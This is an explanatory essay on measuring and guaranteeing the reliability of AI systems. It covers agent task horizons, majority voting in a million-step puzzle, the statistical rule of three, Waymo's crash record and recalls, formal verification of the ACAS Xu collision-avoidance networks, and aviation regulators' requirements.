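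In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models kept improving at tasks that a program can check but were weaker where success requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

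According to figures OpenAI published from its own researchers' work, its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026, a Russian news report). For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs the models.

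This is fast progress, but from a much lower level than METR's tests suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should complete far more than half of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. The figures also don't fit a constant hazard rate, under which doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, turning 46% into 21% rather than the observed 35%. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, as on the Weibull curve, because the agents fail so often at the shorter ones. OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed the tasks they give agents as the models improved, so the comparison over time isn't exact.

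In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasters have relied too much on METR's chart. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. He attributes the gap partly to the tests, which favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but if the 80% horizon on real work grows more slowly than METR's, the dates calculated above are too early for an agent that deals with an airline's customers.

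### A million moves without an error

These forecasts assume that an agent works alone and that its errors compound. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the compounding without improving the model. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

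In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution could usually handle the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. This is expected because errors compound, so a model that gets 99% of moves right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row.

Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate request to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each request until one reply led every other by a set number of votes, then used that reply as the starting point for the next move. They discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

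To see why voting helps so much, suppose that each vote is correct with probability *p* and that all wrong votes agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one side leads by *k* votes. If *k* is 3, the correct move might win by four votes to one, and a particular sequence of those votes has probability *p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*). Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong move wins, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>. The correct sequence is more likely by a factor of (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))<sup>3</sup>, and this factor is the same for every sequence in which the correct move wins by three.

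The same factor applies to every such pair when the required lead is three, because the winner always has exactly three votes more than the loser. For a lead of *k*, the odds that the correct move wins are therefore (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> to 1, and its probability of winning is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance that the vote picks the right move, raised to the power of the number of moves. If 99% of votes are correct, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of picking the right move by 99. With a lead of three, the vote is wrong about once in 970,000 moves, and the chance of completing the puzzle is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to about 99%.

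At this accuracy, reaching a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, because the first three votes usually agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a task 99 times as long.

GPT-4.1 mini made an error in roughly one short reply in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One perfect run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, because a system that succeeds only 34% of the time could easily produce one. The stronger evidence is that the number of undecided moves fell from round to round about as fast as the formula predicts.

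### Steps where the model keeps making the same mistake

The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that on just one of the million moves the model is right only 40% of the time. With a lead of three, the correct move then wins 23% of the time, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle can't exceed 23%. Raising the lead to four lowers that limit to about 16%, because voting reinforces systematic errors even though it removes random ones.

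Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This rules out the possibility that the same moves cause most of the errors. However, the test could easily have missed a handful of unusually hard moves among a million, and the full run did contain some. When the researchers included long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding such replies removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to decide.

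Hard moves are rare in a puzzle where all moves are alike, but hard steps may be more common in other work. Pan and colleagues cite correlated failures, and in METR's data, agents often fail every attempt at the same task. Voting can't help with those tasks. An airline could use several different models or reword the request for each vote, but this helps only if the models don't share the misunderstanding.

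The experiment also depended on a known way to split the task. The researchers gave the model a correct strategy, so it only had to carry out instructions. They chose the puzzle to test whether a language model can follow a plan without error, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program solves it perfectly. They leave automatic ways of finding a good split to other work.

Parts of a refund request could be split in this way. An agent can look up the booking, copy out the fare rule, count the days since the flight and calculate the amount. Several votes on each step would catch most slips before the airline paid any money. The method is less useful for deciding whether a customer's unusual situation counts as a bereavement under the airline's policy. The votes could all agree and still be wrong, and the airline could not give the agent a strategy that settles every case.

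## Self-driving cars and the limits of testing

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they use, but the distance is too short to compare death rates. The record also combines many versions of the software, one of which made the cars drive past stopped school buses. Testing alone is a slow way to rule out rare failures, because a developer needs about three million miles without a particular failure to show that it happens less than once in a million miles.

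### The rule of three

An airline needs about 3,000 correct replies in a row to claim that its chatbot's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the same ratio holds for any small failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Once this chance is down to 5%, testers who have seen no failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. That happens when

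*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Miles or hours can take the place of trials. Testers can still support the claim after one failure, but they need about 4.7 ÷ *p* trials in total, or about 6.3 ÷ *p* after two.

A system can easily fail this test even if it is more reliable than claimed. A system whose true failure rate is half of *p* has only a 22% chance of completing 3 ÷ *p* trials without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of *p* has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs either a system much more reliable than claimed or a much longer test.

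### Three billion hours for flight software

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, so a test would need three billion hours without a failure to show that the limit is met. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 computers running at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure. Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts and found that neither helps enough.

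One shortcut is to extrapolate from past repairs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. As with two chatbots that check each other, this helps much less if the versions make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would have to test for joint failures directly to show that they are rare enough for an aircraft, and that takes as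 long as the original test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the limit of one failure in a billion hours had prompted the earlier paper. The software may well be that reliable, but testing can't show this before it flies.

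### How many miles a car needs

Matching human drivers is a much easier target for a self-driving car. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death, which is the figure in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need over 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways to test safety, and that regulation has to adapt as evidence comes in.

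The count applies to one system in one set of conditions. Butler and Finelli treat a repaired program as a new one, so testers have to measure its failure rate again unless they trust an extrapolation. Few versions of a self-driving system stay in use long enough for this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo began to replace it on 5 November. NHTSA (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so this release probably covered around 15 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only show that the death rate was below 20 per 100 million miles, which is about 18 times the human rate.

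A new city or a change in the weather also weakens the evidence, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's figures come from five areas with little or no snow, so they are weak evidence about driving in snow.

Starting again from zero after every update is too strict, however, because most of the software and the engineers' other evidence carry over. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence people had before launch. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than human drivers and 10% sure that it is only as safe as they are. After 15 million miles without a death, the engineers should be 91% sure that it is ten times safer, and after 100 million miles, 96%. Most of their confidence still comes from the evidence they had before launch, so the result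 depends heavily on how good that evidence is.

### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) published its latest comparison in September. It covers 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta, all without a human driver. Waymo counts every crash of the given severity, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
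|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% rarer, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% rarer.

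Waymo made these calculations itself, but others can repeat them because it publishes the data and must report its crashes to NHTSA. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) reports that a later peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

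The closest thing to an outside check comes from the insurer Swiss Re, though it worked with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. Its researchers used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They excluded freeways, kept only passenger vehicles and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, the researchers raised their estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

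Location matters more than this correction. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, where Waymo's rate is 71% lower. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the data to compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers alone. The figures therefore show that Waymo is safer than the actual mix of drivers on those roads, but not how much safer it would be than an attentive driver.

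### Why deaths are still hard to compare

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. They would also have had about 1,000 injury crashes, which is enough to reveal a large difference.

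Waymo's cars have now driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they don't meet the test, which requires a single unchanged system and no deaths. Waymo has changed its software many times, and it includes any deaths in the "serious injury" category.

Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. A man died after a car in Dallas struck him in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos would include him, but a count of deaths that Waymos caused probably would not.

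Waymo has two good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and in simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and reconstructions of human mistakes might not reveal a new kind of fatal error by the software.

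### School buses and closed roads

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. With the software Waymo deployed in September 2025, its cars stopped but sometimes drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A change to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour caused it to wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus.

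Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, had updated all affected cars by 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. A software recall can be an update that the company sends to the cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so these violations don't appear in the crash comparison, however many there are.

Waymo's school bus passing incidents continued after the repair. Austin's school district said five occurred after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By late January the district had recorded 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026).

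NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes one of them. On 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a sensible query, but the system as a whole failed because it relied on a person who made a mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

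In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period and police don't see every violation. Under the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters with stopped school buses, however many miles it has driven, to show that it illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000.

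Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports at least 13 such entries in five weeks. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, so its 82% figure doesn't measure this risk.

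Other failures can affect the whole fleet at once. Head Topics describes a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos stalled at dead traffic lights and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The rule of three treats each mile as an independent trial, but cars running the same software can all fail at the same time for the same reason. According to The Verge Today (2026), blocked intersections and delayed ambulances rarely appear in the data Waymo must report.

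### Is "safer than people, on average, here" a guarantee?

Waymo's record has all five parts of a guarantee. The property is a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers have, and NHTSA's reporting rules largely specify what counts as an injury crash. The operating conditions are surface streets in five urban areas. The strength is an 82% reduction, with a margin of error, and the evidence is public. This is far more than any airline has for its chatbot, and Waymo obtained it without a theory of how its neural networks generalise.

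For a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, the average is the right measure because it determines how many people get hurt. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. A city that insisted on proof of perfect driving would keep relying on human drivers, who crash more.

The record is weaker evidence about the next software release, which may have a fault that no earlier release had. Like the chatbot's average, the record can also hide a fault that appears only in a rare situation, such as driving past every stopped school bus. To rule this out, regulators would need to set separate limits for school buses, construction sites and emergency vehicles, and count how often the cars encounter each of these.

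*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an online essay, makes much the same argument as Arvan about finite evidence and calls even a perfect track record "necessary yet insufficient". A commenter replies that self-driving cars show that neural networks can reach "around 6-nines reliability", or about one failure in a million. Waymo's record supports this claim on familiar streets, where its cars drive about 1.5 million miles per injury crash. But the number of nines depends on whether one counts miles, trips or decisions. The essay is also about conditions outside the record, and more miles on the same streets don't test those.

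### The comparison with aviation

People who find Waymo's evidence sufficient can point out that aviation doesn't meet the stricter standard either. Its regulators rely on design rules, a disciplined development process and experience from aircraft already in service, not on a billion hours of measured operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods didn't give trustworthy results. The paper adds that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

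The reply shows that a failure rate can be guaranteed without first measuring one that low. Waymo similarly says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks that decision afterwards against its own crash statistics.

But the reply works only if the design rules and the experience are as informative for a car as for an aircraft. Experience is most useful when the design stays the same, yet Waymo replaced the software in its whole fleet within 12 days. Replacing software that fast helps to repair a fault, but it can also spread a new one to every car before anyone notices.

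Design rules are harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical software needs mathematical proof, and that such proof is practical only if engineers design the system to make it possible. Waymo could write one part of the school-bus requirement precisely enough for a proof, as "stay stopped while the red lights are flashing". But the car also has to recognise the lights from camera images, in rain, in glare and from any angle, and nobody has an exact specification of what a school bus with flashing lights looks like.

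## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

In 2017 researchers proved that neural networks for steering drones away from other aircraft follow several exact rules, even on inputs nobody had tried. Other researchers later calculated that drones following the same networks' advice could still collide, because the rules covered individual pieces of advice rather than whole flights. Verification tools have since become much faster, and they can prove some properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. They still cannot verify a general-purpose chatbot, because it is too large and has no exact specification.

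### A lookup table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needed over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Developers trained neural networks as an early prototype of a replacement, and these reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes.

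The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values). Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can carry on. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights.

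Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones, which a proof can also cover.

### Two neurons by hand

Each neuron passes on the sum of its weighted inputs only if that sum is positive, a rule called a ReLU. A neuron is therefore either on or off, and knowing which neurons are on reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which computers handle easily.

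Take a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to calculate a range for each neuron separately. The two neurons each output a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct, but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, and the method does not account for both receiving the same *x*. In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the looseness grows.

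An exact proof needs only two cases, because the state of the first neuron determines the state of the second. If the first neuron is on, *x* is positive, so the second neuron is off and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is off, *x* is zero or negative, so the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

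Splitting on all 300 neurons would produce 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids nearly all of them. An engineer describes the network and the opposite of the desired property as a list of constraints, and the program searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

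Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats each neuron's input and output as two variables, whose values may temporarily be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the range of every variable, which often settles whether a neuron is on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

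### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the kind known as 3-SAT, each clause requires at least one of three conditions to be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can hold together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron is enough to calculate

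1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

which is 1 if at least one of the conditions *a*, *b* and *c* is true and 0 if none is. A network can contain one such part for each clause and add up the results, with a few extra neurons to keep every input close to 0 or 1. For a puzzle with 100 clauses, asking whether the total can reach 100 (or very nearly) is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

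This is a milder obstacle than undecidability, because Reluplex always finishes given enough time. The result also concerns the worst case, and the networks engineers want to check may be much easier than networks that encode logic puzzles.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

Earlier tools designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer:

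| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
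| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
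| 10. Far-away intruder, in another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. In this case the specification was wrong, even though experts had written it for a task with five inputs and five possible answers.

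Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness, which means that changing a given input by less than a chosen amount never alters the advice. Of the five inputs they tried, three were robust to the largest change tested and the other two only to smaller changes.

### From the network to the aircraft

The proof of Property 3 is correct, but it applies only under narrow conditions. The intruder must be 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, and the two aircraft must be approaching each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and passing within 500 feet already counts as a near collision, so the network's advice comes too late to help.

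An aircraft's safety depends on how it moves after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent near collisions over whole flights. They made assumptions that favour safety: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows all advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

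They first rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on all of them. They then divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the near collision. They repeated this step until either no positions were left, which proved that the near collisions in that group can't occur, or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had a complete path from a safe start to a near collision.

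The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Near collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

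The drone that turned back is the more troubling case, because it would have been safe without the system. Perhaps no advice could have saved the slow drone once the intruder was in range, though Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. Developers usually judge such a system by how many near collisions it prevents overall, and it can do well by that measure without preventing them all.

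Random simulations rarely find these flights. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, and got only about seven near collisions. A test of 1.5 million encounters would usually have found none. The drone flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these near collisions, whereas the backward search found one in which it flew at 964.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The guarantee covers flights and not just a network's output, but it applies only to the networks with rounded inputs. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the danger zone between checks. Even the lowest speed it covers, about 680 miles per hour,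 is faster than an airliner cruises. Any proof of this kind also depends on a mathematical description of the surroundings, and two aircraft in an empty sky are much easier to describe than most of the places where people use AI.

### Errors in the proofs themselves

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The network that runs on a drone therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof. Reluplex also rounds its own calculations, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that monitoring does not guarantee a correct result.

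Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can undermine verification in practice. They developed an efficient way to search for inputs that violate robustness claims a verifier has supposedly proved, and constructed networks that make another type of verifier give wrong results. One remedy, used in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), is to replace each number with a small range that is certain to contain the exact value. Rounding matters most when two advisories have almost equal scores, or when someone is deliberately looking for a failure.

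Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. At the annual competition for these tools, a tool loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it gains for a correct one. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof, which would let others check the result without trusting the tool.

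### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 24, with 3,373 problems in total. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but tools now get only 116 seconds for each problem.

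The winning method improves on interval bounds by using straight lines to limit each neuron's output. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's output is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and the second's is never more than (−*x* + 1)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the *x* and gives the exact upper limit, 1, without splitting. In larger networks the lines give inexact limits, so the tool splits cases where necessary and processes many at once on graphics chips.

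The figure of 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. Almost a third of the problems concern very small text classifiers, and the participants vote on which sets of problems count in the main track. A network's size alone is also a poor guide to what a tool has proved about it. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but some of the problems about it allow only a single pixel to change.

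Many of the image problems concern local robustness, for example whether a photo keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1 part in 255. Such a proof covers only one photo and its near-copies, so it doesn't show whether the network will label the next photo correctly. A few problem sets concern physical behaviour. One combines a network with the equations of motion of a simple machine. The task is to determine whether the machine stays safe from every starting state in a given range, but its state consists of only two to six numbers.

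The set closest to a chatbot is safeNLP. It tests two filters, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that detects medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and tested whether verifiers could prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. An airline could build a similar filter to send questions about bereavement fares to its staff. But the proof would cover only the small network, not the language model, which could convert a customer's new wording into numbers outside every box.

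The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but these ones process images. One set was limited to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights because larger transformers are so hard to verify.

### Proofs from understanding a network

Understanding how a network works might let a verifier check far fewer cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on a one-layer transformer trained to pick the largest number in a short list. The researchers worked out parts of the network's mechanism and used them to prove a minimum accuracy with less calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a bound that holds even in the worst case. A wrong explanation can only weaken the bound or lengthen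 the proof, so it can't produce a false guarantee.

An explanation never fits the weights perfectly, so the proof has to assume that all the small leftover errors do as much harm as possible at once, much as interval bounds assume that both neurons reach their maximum together. The researchers found that these errors compound and are a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might accept estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case limits, but the result would no longer be a proof. They also leave open whether the method works for larger models or harder tasks. A proof about a chatbot would also need a definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest number in a list.

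### What aviation regulators ask for

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) calls for evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within declared operating conditions. The agency does not ask for a proof that covers every input. The evidence includes the choice and quality of the training data, robustness tests, a realistic role for people, and monitoring after the system enters service. The amount of evidence depends on the risk, and the use of AI must not lower the expected level of safety. If someone fully and independently checks an AI tool's output, the tool itself may not need approval.

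Much of this was still guidance or a proposal in 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026.

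The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the two bodies' slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's programme, sets a target of June 2027 for an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

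A formal proof can be one kind of evidence among several, as in the FAA's approach to complex conventional systems. This makes sense for the ACAS Xu prototype, because the ten properties alone would have been a poor basis for approval.

### Scale and specification

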